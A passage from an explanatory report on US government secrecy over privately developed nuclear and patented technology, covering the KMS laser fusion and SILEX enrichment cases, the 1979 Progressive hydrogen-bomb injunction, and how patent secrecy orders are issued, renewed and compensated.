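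The officials also suspected that the idea was not wholly private. Brueckner had been a consultant at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. He had also done his early laser calculations with government money. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), he denied stealing the idea but accepted that his knowledge of the bomb had in some way influenced his designs. The KMS case is therefore a weaker test of the born-secret claim than a case involving a physicist who had worked only from published papers.

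Without Part 26, the Commission returned to its 1950s practice of negotiating no-cost contracts, like the no-fund contracts its own lawyers had opposed two years earlier. A company that signed accepted the Commission's security rules and could continue its research. Even Barrett thought that the Commission could control Restricted Data through a contract, so it no longer had to prove that Congress had given it power over outsiders. The General Counsel's office had objected to a regulation that forced people to sign, whereas KMS was formally free to refuse. But KMS was in a poor position to bargain because the Commission had just told it to stop work.

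Brueckner recalled in 2008 that he and Siegel had met the Commission's leaders, including its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, and that the dispute had delayed them by only a few months. He remembered the Commission as strict but fair. Wellerstein noted that the letters from the time give a different impression.

The Commission was also KMS's competitor. John Nuckolls, a physicist at its Livermore weapons laboratory in California, had begun secret work on a different method of laser fusion in 1960. Siegel started telling newspapers that the government was trying to silence his company. In May 1972 the Commission allowed Nuckolls to speak publicly about laser fusion for the first time, and in September he published the basic method in the journal *Nature*. According to Scienceline, KMS largely lost its competitive advantage because anyone could now develop the technology. Brueckner told Wellerstein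 he had been upset that Nuckolls could disclose things that secrecy had kept out of Brueckner's own earlier papers.

KMS continued through a subsidiary, KMS Fusion. On 1 May 1974 it became the first organisation in the United States to produce neutrons from laser fusion, a sign that some of the fuel had fused. Soon afterwards it asked the Commission for funding, according to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. Brueckner left that year. His calculations had suggested that about a kilojoule of laser energy would ignite the fuel, but that estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand. Siegel suffered a fatal stroke in 1975 while testifying to Congress to seek government support. By 1976 the company was working for the government under a paid contract, GAO reported.

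Brueckner's patent application was delayed for much longer than the few months he remembered losing in the laboratory. He applied for a patent on his fuel pellets on 13 July 1970, and the Commissioner of Patents issued a secrecy order that October. The order remained in force until October 1974, when the Atomic Energy Commission declassified the application. The Patent Office then refused the patent under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. The office's appeal board treated the pellets as such an invention.

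In June 1980 a federal appeals court reversed that decision because the pellets also had non-weapon uses. The DOE had taken Brueckner's side, arguing that Congress meant to allow patents on the non-weapon uses of dual-use inventions. The patent issued in October 1981, eleven years after he applied. Brueckner told Wellerstein that he never made any money from his fusion patents because they belonged to KMS.

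Parts of laser fusion research stayed secret for another decade. In December 1993, the DOE decided to declassify some of it, and foreign researchers could then see detailed results from Livermore, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

### SILEX

Officials also kept watching private work on uranium enrichment. In 1972 the Commission published a notice instructing "any person" working on ways to separate isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses, to contact it once they had demonstrated a process. The Commission would then advise them on what was classified. It was asking for cooperation like that which Part 26 would have required, but from people who might never have dealt with the government.

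Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the DOE's Office of Classification, pointed out this notice to Secrecy News after the newsletter mistakenly described a later case, SILEX, as the only private information ever classified under the Act. He recalled at least one other, a process resembling atomic vapour laser isotope separation. He also said officials had long approached private researchers whose work they thought needed review.

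SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) is a process that uses precisely tuned laser light to add energy to molecules that contain one isotope, which makes them easier to separate from the rest. Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing it in 1992. In 1996 the company sold USEC the rights to evaluate and further develop the process. USEC was an American enrichment company that the federal government owned until 1998.

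On 26 June 2001 the DOE announced in a brief Federal Register notice that the Secretary of Energy had classified "certain elements" of the process, which it did not identify, as privately generated Restricted Data. This was the first notice under the DOE's rule on private information, in force since 1998. An official told Secrecy News that the classification process had been "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision. They may have had little reason to, because they planned to enrich uranium rather than publish the method, and secrecy could help keep it from competitors.

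The American government's partial classification of SILEX has not stopped its commercial development. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), which now holds the exclusive licence to use SILEX on uranium, operates a test plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, two foreign companies own GLE, with Silex Systems holding 51% and Canada's Cameco 49%. The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment LLC Classified Matter Protection* shows that GLE still keeps classified material at the test plant.

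GLE gave up an earlier licence for a full-scale plant in Wilmington in January 2021, while its ownership was changing. It then planned a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, to extract usable uranium from the depleted uranium that the DOE stores there. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported on 1 December that the NRC had licensed the Paducah plant. GLE hasn't yet made a final decision to invest. It expects the plant, if built, to be the first commercial laser enrichment plant in the world, about 25 years after the DOE classified parts of the process.

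As of 2021, SILEX was the most recent known case, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Earlier cases are harder to count because no rule before 1998 required officials to announce that they had classified private work, and a company that quietly stopped its research might leave little public trace. Weston-Dawkes's recollections suggest that informal approaches were more common than the few known cases imply.

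### Why companies complied

The companies had practical reasons to cooperate even if they doubted that the Act covered their work. The four centrifuge firms held government permits. KMS needed permission to continue and later needed federal money. GLE needs a federal licence to enrich uranium commercially in the United States, depends on the DOE's uranium stockpile, and has received DOE funding. If one of these companies had gone to court and won the right to publish its research, it would still have needed the government's help to use it. A lawsuit could also have damaged the company's relationship with the government and revealed its methods to competitors.

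The government also had reasons to avoid court. Its lawyers had disagreed about whether the Act covered private work, and a judge might have sided with Barrett. Officials could keep the information secret through a contract or an uncontested decision without risking a ruling against them.

This approach worked only if the researcher wanted something from the government. A writer who only wanted to publish needed no permit, funding or uranium, and had little to gain from a no-cost contract. According to Quist, the government has gone to court only once to control Restricted Data held by a private party that refused to comply, in a case against *The Progressive*, a political magazine.

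## What happened in the Progressive magazine case?

*The Progressive* was a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Its managing editor, Samuel Day, believed that secrecy about nuclear weapons kept Americans from debating the arms race. In 1978 the magazine asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force captain, to write about that secrecy. Morland, who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, spent six months reading, interviewing officials, and visiting weapons factories and museums. The government never argued that he had seen classified material.

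His article explained in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 Day sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government-funded laboratory in Illinois that does not design weapons. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), the physicists found serious technical errors, but also ideas that were new to them and seemed plausible. They thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably reach the same ideas. The draft gave none of the measurements needed to build a bomb, and a country that started from it would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars.

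Most of the four saw no harm in publication, but George Stanford worried that the article would remove some of the bomb's mystique and prompt research that would not otherwise have begun. Day replied that mystique would not stop a government that had the industry and the desire to build hydrogen bombs. He thought the real effect of the mystique was to keep the public ignorant.

Another reviewer's copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the magazine not to print the article and then gave the draft to the DOE. On 27 February the magazine delivered its own copy to the department, and Day asked officials to check the article's technical accuracy. They replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On 2 March Duane Sewell, the DOE's assistant secretary for defence programmes, offered to help the editors rewrite those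 passages so they could publish the rest. Five days later the magazine's lawyer answered that it would print the article unless the government promptly obtained a court order.

The government sued on 8 March, seeking an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. The next day Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order, which barred publication until he could hold a fuller hearing. Two weeks later, James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'*, an article in the New York Law Journal, that the government's theory did not require it to show that anyone had leaked the information or that an official had ever classified it.

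### The preliminary injunction

Warren held the hearing on 26 March. To grant a preliminary injunction, he had to consider whether the government was likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and how that harm compared with the harm an injunction would do to the magazine and the public. He knew of no earlier case in which an American court had stopped a publication in this way.

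In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) held that section 224(b) of the Act, which does not require an intent to do harm, applied to the magazine. He read the words "communicates, transmits or discloses" to cover publication in a magazine, and found that the editors had reason to believe the data would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He also held that the statute, as applied here, was neither vague nor overbroad. A vague law fails to tell people what it forbids, and an overbroad one forbids protected speech along with speech the government may punish.

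The magazine's lawyers had argued that the Act never mentions publication. They relied on Justice Byron White's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, which left room for a prior restraint if Congress had authorised it expressly and within appropriate limits. They said the Act had no such limits because it covered all information on its subject, regardless of where it came from or how many people already knew it. They also argued that an ordinary citizen could not find out which facts officials had declassified. Warren rejected these objections in a few sentences. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) later noted that both sides had claimed support from the Act's legislative history, but neither had cited anything decisive. All the earlier reported cases under the section had involved espionage.

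Warren did not discuss whether Congress had meant the Act to cover private work, the question that had divided government lawyers in 1965. The government had told him in a footnote that even Morland's own original ideas would be Restricted Data, because Congress had made such information "classified at birth". The committee thought Warren had arguably accepted this without saying so. That seems right, because he could not have applied section 224(b) to the article unless he regarded its contents as Restricted Data.

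### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The magazine also argued that there was no secret to protect, because any diligent researcher could find the information in public sources and other nations already had it or could get it. Warren disagreed. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find in the public record. Published sources suggested possible designs, but in his view none correctly described the type used in American weapons.

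The government argued that it could classify and censor public information once someone had drawn the pieces together in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It did not claim that everything in the article was new. Warren largely accepted the government's argument, reasoning that Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant facts, ask the right questions and guess correctly. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine, which few other people could have done.

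The magazine countered with *United States v. Heine*, a 1945 appeals court decision about a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. He had compiled them from magazines, technical catalogues, conversations and exhibits at a world's fair. The court noted that these sources were lawfully open to anyone willing to find and sift them. The magazine concluded that public information could not justify either a prosecution or an injunction.

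The government relied partly on lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. In one, a researcher demanded the names that officials had deleted from files on the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., arguing that he could already identify many of them. The judge replied that the names were not public just because an expert could piece them together. This case supports the government's position less than it appears to, because the researcher was asking for the government's own records, and the ruling did not stop him from publishing the names he had worked out.

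Warren's approach is especially problematic for original research, because a scientist who combines published results to reach a new conclusion is doing what Morland did. The more skill the work requires, the more easily the government can argue that the conclusion was not already public.

### Comparing the risks

Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers decision did not protect the magazine. The papers covered events three to twenty years old. The government had shown no convincing harm from their publication beyond embarrassment. And no statute had authorised an injunction in that case, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one against the magazine.

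He was right about the statute, but he understated the harm that the justices had recognised in 1971, because at least one justice in the majority expected more than embarrassment. White wrote that he was confident disclosing the most sensitive documents would substantially damage public interests, yet he still voted to let the newspapers publish.

Warren's main argument compared the harms of the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference a "disparity of risk". The Supreme Court had said in 1931 that a government might stop a newspaper from publishing troop movements in wartime, and Warren thought the technical parts of the article were comparable, since a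 nuclear war could now begin without warning.

However, Warren did not expect the article to cause a catastrophe directly. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb took a large, sophisticated industry, but he feared it "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation develop one faster. Two days later, in his formal findings, he wrote that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage, because it would speed up foreign weapons programmes. Even a faster programme would take time, and the country would then have to use or threaten to use the bomb. This chain of events would not be immediate, even though a nuclear war could start suddenly.

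Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The Argonne physicists who reviewed the draft had similarly told the magazine that Morland could criticise secrecy with far less specific comments. But the editors wanted to include the details as evidence that a reporter without a clearance could work out the supposed secret.

The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren then proposed that a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge try to negotiate the deletions within ten days. The parties did not agree, and he issued the injunction that afternoon.

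### The experts disagree

The government submitted affidavits (sworn written statements) from the secretaries of state, defence and energy, the heads of both weapons laboratories, and several physicists. Warren singled out the affidavit of Hans Bethe, who had written an article on the hydrogen bomb that the Atomic Energy Commission cut in 1950. Bethe said that Morland had correctly described the essential design, despite some technical errors, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government weapons programmes knew it. According to one government affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of excerpts that the magazine printed in May 1979, the countries that had hydrogen bombs had taken two to nine years to progress from a fission bomb. The government argued that the article could shorten that time for others.

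For the defence, Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, said that a physicist could quickly reach Morland's conclusions from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. Postol set out the reasoning in a second affidavit, which the government kept secret. Morland writes in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, became the defence's star witness. The government also suppressed much of Kidder's affidavit.

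Five other physicists who supported the defence could not legally read the article. The Justice Department had not cleared three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused on principle to apply for clearance. The magazine's lawyers needed clearances to see the secret filings, and could not discuss them with their clients.

The experts were really arguing about how hard it was to deduce the design, which is difficult to judge once you know the answer. A defence affidavit made this point about the government's witnesses, who had worked with classified information for years, but it also applies to the defence's experts. Kidder was a weapons designer, and the Argonne physicists had read Morland's draft before they concluded that others would think of the same ideas. The physicists admitted that some of the ideas had not occurred to them, but said they had never tried to solve the problem.

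Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that it would only add more opinions to both sides. He acknowledged that wise and patriotic people could hold opposite views of the case. His decision therefore rested largely on comparing the risks of each possible error. Under that approach, the government will usually win when experts disagree and one of the errors could lead to nuclear war.

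### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

When Morland finished his article, readers had no way to know whether it was right. Even the Argonne physicists could not tell how closely his diagrams matched a real weapon. If officials had followed their own rule against confirming or denying such articles, readers might have taken this one for another guess.

To get an injunction, however, the government had to persuade a judge that the information was both accurate and dangerous. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence and a physicist, swore that Morland had correctly described the bomb's basic principles in general terms. Jack Rosengren, a physicist and DOE consultant, swore that Morland's article went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design used in the American stockpile. The government filed both statements publicly. Several scientists at Argonne and Livermore complained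 to Congress that this was a serious breach of security. Sewell told a reporter that the DOE and the Justice Department had determined that Rosengren's affidavit was unclassified.

The government could have tried to file everything in secret, but even the existence of the lawsuit suggested that Morland was close to the truth. Officials face this dilemma under the Atomic Energy Act whenever a private person threatens to publish an accurate guess, because suing draws attention to the guess and ignoring it may let it spread.

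On 25 April 1979 the four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn and asked Congress to investigate the release of classified information in the case. The DOE classified their letter. Seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The *Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper, ran it under the headline *Letter questions gov't secrecy* and told readers that the government had declared it classified. The DOE declassified the letter on 19 March 1980, the day before a congressional hearing on the case.

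In December 1979, Livermore began investigating whether Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the laboratory, had mishandled classified information, partly in one of the three affidavits he wrote for the court. An internal memorandum the next month noted that the DOE had reportedly declassified the information since, and that some people thought this would make a successful prosecution harder. The House Committee on Government Operations listed questions that the case had left unanswered, including whether the department delayed declassification in politically sensitive cases to strengthen possible prosecutions.

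### The June ruling

The injunction covered more than the article. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979) in June that he could not confirm or deny what other people had published. He gave the example of Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter who had researched the subject in public libraries and whose newspaper had printed the results.

By then the magazine had asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. Its lawyers had learned that two government weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The defence said the reports had been there for several years. The government admitted that it had declassified them by mistake, and both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts the government regarded as the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

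Warren's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 15 June, left the injunction in place. He ruled that an accidental declassification did not legally put the reports in the public domain, particularly because officials had removed them when they discovered the error. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had already obtained the information. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as speculative and said only Morland had described all three concepts comprehensively and accurately.

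This made it very hard to show that a nuclear secret had become public. The library reports were authoritative, but they did not count because they had been released by mistake. The press articles had been published deliberately, but they were vague and no official had confirmed them, so they did not count either. Warren had reason to treat official confirmation as important, because readers trust it more than a reporter's guess. But the government itself had given Morland's article much of that authority.

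Warren's opinion was secret too. In November Knoll, in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, complained that the defendants had still not been allowed to read it.

### The Hansen letter

The magazine had appealed, but the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit refused to speed up the case. On 2 July the Supreme Court also declined to order a faster appeal, with two justices dissenting. The majority said the magazine had lost any right to a quick hearing through its own delays in filing motions and briefs.

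On 27 August, Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who followed nuclear weapons as a hobby, sent a letter about hydrogen bomb design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. It disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. DOE officials tried to warn each recipient that the letter was classified.

The appeals court heard the *Progressive* case on 13 September and refused a government request to close the hearing. By then, according to Knoll, the government was arguing that the First Amendment did not protect "technical" information at all. Knoll also reported that the government had conceded that two of the three concepts were already public, and said that Morland had got the third wrong. Knoll was not a neutral observer, but if he reported this correctly, the government had undermined its own claim that the article was dangerously accurate.

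Two days later the government obtained a restraining order in San Francisco against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print Hansen's letter. The order did not bind anyone else. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* published the letter in full. Officials had not known that the newspaper had a copy. The Justice Department announced the next day that it would drop both cases. It also opened a criminal inquiry into possible violations of the Act and of the court orders.

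Knoll and his lawyers had thought they were winning, and had suspected that the government would take the first face-saving chance to declare the case moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute for a court to decide. On 24 September they asked the appeals court to rule anyway. They warned that the government could keep choosing its targets and dropping cases that went badly, so that no higher court would ever review the Act.

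The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit gave no opinion on whether Warren had been right. Knoll wrote that it vacated (cancelled) the injunction on 28 September, and MTSU also describes the injunction as vacated. The published entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, consists of the single word "DISMISSED". Both can be true, because a court can cancel an injunction and dismiss the appeal when a case becomes moot. The magazine published Morland's article in its November issue, after being restrained for more than six months.

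### The threat of prosecution

The criminal inquiry was still open when a House subcommittee questioned DOE officials on 20 March 1980. Sewell testified that the Act had worked. Representative Paul McCloskey of California found this hard to understand, since the information had come out and the government had charged nobody. He asked whether the department's key weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. Eric Fygi, the DOE's deputy general counsel, answered, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases."

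McCloskey then suggested the government was delaying a decision on prosecution to frighten scientists into silence. Fygi said the delay might have that effect, but that this was not a deliberate policy. In June the DOE told the subcommittee that the Act had been an effective legal mechanism because two courts had enforced it, and blamed the eventual publication on unfortunate events. It opposed any major change to the law.

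Fygi's answer suggests another reason for the government to avoid a final ruling. An untested law can still deter a physicist who does not know whether a court would uphold it.

### What the settlement decided

The parties settled on 4 September 1980. Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone for violating the Atomic Energy Act in connection with the case. About 95% of the secret court papers became public. Most of the rest went into a new category of "sensitive data" for five years, during which people could read it but not quote it word for word. Warren refused to make the government pay the defendants' legal costs of about $250,000.

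Warren also refused to remove his orders from the record, so lawyers can still cite his opinions, but those opinions have limited authority. A district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and Warren had decided only that the government was likely to win. The case never reached a final judgment. The appeals court did not review his view that the Act covers magazine articles, his finding that public facts can together form a secret, or his conclusion that the First Amendment allowed the injunction.

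## How does a patent secrecy order work?

In the *Progressive* case, the government had to persuade a judge before it could stop publication. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, a defence agency can stop the publication of a patent application without getting a judge's approval or first giving the applicant a hearing.

Congress first authorised secrecy orders in 1917, after the United States entered the First World War, for wartime use only. In 1940 it extended the power to peacetime. The Patent Office, now the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), issued more than 11,000 orders between 1940 and 1945, according to *Fact of the Week* (2019), a summary by the technology policy institute ITIF of research by the economist Daniel Gross. The Commissioner of Patents cancelled 6,575 of them after the war, but nearly 2,400 orders were in force by 1951, according to the encyclopedia entry *Invention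 Secrecy Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The permanent law that followed, known as the 1951 Act, took effect on 1 February 1952.

The one-year limit on peacetime orders does not apply during a national emergency declared by the president, when any order in force lasts until six months after the emergency ends. President Harry Truman declared an emergency in December 1950 because of the Korean War, and neither he nor his successors ended it. The powers that depended on his declaration ended in September 1978 under a 1976 law, so agencies did not have to renew any secrecy order until March 1979. For instance, the order on Keith Brueckner's laser fusion pellets lasted from 1970 to 1974 without needing renewal.

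Presidents have declared many emergencies since, but under the 1976 law they must name the statutes whose emergency powers they intend to use. The Patent Office still treats secrecy orders as lasting one year.

### Screening

Every American patent application goes through a security check. In NWSEO and POPA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the unions for weather service employees and patent examiners told a court that 26 of the patent office's nearly 9,000 examiners screen about 600,000 applications a year. In a later filing, the unions put the number at 25 and said these examiners spend little more than two minutes on each application, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). At two minutes each, the screening would take each examiner about 800 hours a year.

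The screeners look for technologies on the Patent Security Category Review List. The January 1971 edition, now public, included some civilian technology, such as solar cells more than 20% efficient. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page also has a redacted edition from May 2009. The government had not released the current criteria at the time of the Federation of American Scientists' report (2018), so inventors could not check in advance whether their field was on the list.

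The patent office flags nearly 20% of applications for further screening, according to a court declaration by Valencia Martin-Wallace, the acting commissioner for patents, described in Bloomberg Government's *Two More Unions to Push District Court to Block Trump CBA Order* (2025). That would be about 120,000 applications a year, of which a few hundred at most end in a secrecy order.

### Two tests for harm

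Section 181 of the U.S. Code's patent title sets one test for private inventions and another for inventions in which the government has a property interest, such as rights it acquired by funding the research.

For a private invention, the Commissioner first considers whether publication "might" harm national security. If so, the Commissioner must let the defence agencies inspect the application. These are the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and any other agency the president designates, such as the Department of Homeland Security, which George W. Bush added in 2003. Each official who reads the application signs and dates an acknowledgement, which goes into the file. An agency can obtain a secrecy order only if its head, or a delegate, concludes that publication "would" harm national security.

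If the government has a property interest in an invention, the head of the interested agency only has to believe that publication "might" be detrimental to national security. Suppose the Navy reads an application for a new sonar and thinks publication would probably be harmless, but can't rule out harm. It could obtain an order if it had funded the work and owned rights in the invention, but not if a private inventor owned all the rights.

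The two tests may differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because both depend on the agency's opinion. Section 181 does not require the agency to describe the expected damage, whereas an official who classifies information for national security must be able to do so. Once the agency notifies the Commissioner, the Commissioner must issue the secrecy order.

The unions' lawsuit was partly about who makes this judgement. In August 2025 President Donald Trump ended collective bargaining for patent examiners, saying that their office does national security work. The White House said the Patent Office assesses whether releasing an invention could harm national security. The unions replied that defence agencies do this and that the office merely refers applications to them. Each side was partly right about private inventions, because the Commissioner judges whether harm is possible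 and the agency then decides whether it would occur.

The review rarely has to delay publication, since the office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. While the review is under way, the office can't publish until at least six months after filing or three months after sending the application to a defence agency, whichever is later. These rules appear in USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a section of the manual that patent examiners follow. The office doesn't send defence agencies applications for inventions made outside the United States.

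### What an order forbids

The Patent Office issues three types of order:

| Type | When the office uses it | What the applicant may still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application contains export-controlled technology with military or space uses | Disclose the invention for legitimate business within export rules; apply for patents in 18 countries that have security agreements with the United States |
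| 2 | The information is classified or could be, and the owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department | Share the invention under the rules that defence contractors follow for classified information |
| 3 | The other types do not fit, including when an agency outside the Defense Department requests the order | Disclose the invention only with the Commissioner's written consent, although the order often comes with a permit that relaxes this |

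If a defence contractor invents something that could be classified, it can get a type 2 order, which lets it discuss the invention with its cleared staff. A private inventor with the same idea but no security agreement gets a type 3 order, and by default cannot discuss the idea with anyone who did not already know about it.

An order covers the invention as well as the application. The inventor can't describe the invention in a journal article, to an investor, or to an employee who had not heard of it before the order. The order also covers any other application the inventor files that contains a significant part of the same material.

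If US citizens in the United States already know about the invention, the inventor must promptly tell them about the order and the penalties for disclosure. If foreign nationals or people living abroad know about it, the inventor must not mention the order to them, but must report their names to the Patent Office, along with what they learned and when. The manual gives no reason for this difference, but telling a foreign engineer about the order would reveal that the American government thought the invention important, much as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* drew attention to Howard Morland's article.

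Meanwhile, the examiner usually continues to assess whether the invention deserves a patent. If it does, the office notifies the inventor and suspends the application until the order ends. If the examiner issues a final rejection, the inventor must appeal or lose the application, but the appeal board normally won't hear the case while the order is in force. If an agency shows that examination itself might jeopardise the national interest, the Commissioner seals the application and examination stops.

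An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent, because section 182 lets the Commissioner treat the application as abandoned from the date of the violation. Abandonment also cancels any claim against the government for compensation. Section 186 makes it a crime to wilfully disclose the invention without permission while knowing about the order. Prosecutors do not have to show that the disclosure could have harmed the United States, whereas under section 224(b) of the Atomic Energy Act they must show that the defendant had reason to believe it could. A rival who independently invents the same thing and does not know about the order can publish it without breaking this law.

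### Applying for a patent abroad

Section 184 prevents inventors from avoiding American screening by applying in another country first. It requires a foreign filing licence for any invention made in the United States, unless six months have passed since the inventor applied for an American patent. If an inventor in Boston applies to the Patent Office on 1 January, then from July she can apply in Japan without a licence, unless she has received a secrecy order.

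Most inventors don't have to ask for the licence separately, because the office treats an American application as a request for one. A separate petition is mainly for people who want to apply abroad first or can't wait. USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) estimates that the office will receive about 7,100 petitions a year for faster handling, nearly all from people with no corresponding American application. The standard fee is $235, and small businesses pay less.

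An inventor who applies abroad without the required licence can't receive an American patent on the invention, and any patent already granted is invalid. The office can grant a retroactive licence if the mistake was honest and the invention isn't sensitive, and it expects about 144 petitions for these a year. Someone who deliberately breaks the rule faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, the same maximum penalty as for violating a secrecy order.

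This rule applies only to patent applications. It doesn't stop the inventor from using the invention privately or from posting it online without seeking a patent anywhere, although export controls may.

### Renewal and appeal

To renew an order, the agency must determine each year that the national interest still requires secrecy and notify the Commissioner. Agencies renew most orders year after year (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). Roughly 6,000 orders were in force throughout fiscal years 2020 to 2024, but the Patent Office rescinded 81 in that period and none in fiscal 2021.

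An inventor can petition the office to rescind the order, for example by showing that earlier publications have made secrecy futile. The inventor can also offer to delete the sensitive part of the application, if the rest still explains how to make and use the invention. Other petitions ask for permission to tell a particular person about the invention or to apply for a patent in a particular country. The office forwards all of these requests to the defence agency for a decision, so the agency that wanted the order usually decides whether to lift it.

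If the Patent Office denies a petition to rescind the order, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the office. Section 181 sets no standard for deciding the appeal and does not mention a further appeal to a court.

Few inventors object through these channels. The Patent Office expects about five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to disclose an invention or modify an order. Perhaps most applicants accept the orders. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reports that most orders cover inventions developed with government support, and contractors who already work under security rules lose little by keeping one more secret. But an inventor who expects the agency to refuse also has little reason to pay a lawyer for a petition.

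### The increase in 2024

The Patent Office releases yearly totals of secrecy orders but not the inventions they cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* page reproduces the office's figures by fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. Orders on purely private inventions are called John Doe orders.

| Fiscal year | New orders | John Doe orders | Orders rescinded | In effect at year end |
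|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

The office issued almost three times as many new orders in 2024 as in 2023. The 143 orders it issued in fiscal 2011 were at the time the most since 1998, according to FAS. The unions' estimate of about 50 orders a year fits 2020 and 2021 but is far too low for 2024.

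Nearly all of the increase came from three sponsors. The Navy's new orders rose from 55 to 168, the Air Force's from 43 to 113, and those of the Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviews sensitive exports for the Pentagon, from 2 to 46. All three types of secrecy order became more common, but Type 2 orders, which protect classified information held by companies with security agreements, rose most sharply, from 8 to 94.

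The office gives no reason for the increase. A change in how it counts renewals seems unlikely, because the total in effect rose by 316, exactly the number of new orders minus the number rescinded. Agencies may have been clearing a backlog from the pandemic, but that could explain at most half of the jump. The office issued about 104 new orders a year in the five years before 2020, according to earlier figures from the Federation of American Scientists, and only 193 in total from 2020 to 2022. That total is about 120 fewer than the earlier rate would have produced, while the number issued in 2024 exceeded the earlier annual rate by about 250.

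The absence of John Doe orders in 2024 is just as puzzling. Private inventions accounted for almost half of new orders in 2020 and 2021, and for 39 of 132 in 2017. If the zero is right, the government had a property interest in all 356 inventions in 2024. That is possible even though type 3 orders, which officials use for sensitive inventions whose owners have no defence security agreement, rose from 26 to 102 that year, because the government can hold rights in those inventions too. But John Doe orders had earlier dropped from 29 to 1 and then returned to 25, which suggests that the office may not have counted them consistently. The zero is therefore weak evidence that agencies have stopped imposing secrecy on private inventors.

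The published series ends with fiscal 2024, so it's not yet clear whether the increase lasted.

### Compensation

An inventor under a secrecy order can seek compensation under section 183 for damage the order caused and for any government use of the invention that resulted from the application. The inventor can file a claim once the Patent Office confirms that it would grant the patent if not for the order. If the office has sealed the application, examiners cannot confirm this, so the inventor apparently has to wait until the order ends. The right to claim expires six years after the patent issues.

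The inventor applies for compensation to the agency that requested the order, not to the Patent Office. The two sides can agree on a full and final settlement. If they can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. For example, an agency that values the loss at $100,000 could pay up to $75,000, and an inventor who thought the loss was $1 million could then ask a court for another $925,000. Inventors who don't apply to the agency can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but only after the patent issues. People who made the invention while working full-time for the government can't claim compensation.

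Few inventors have used this process. When the House Committee on Government Operations examined the programme in 1980, it counted only 29 claims, although the Patent Office had been issuing orders for decades.

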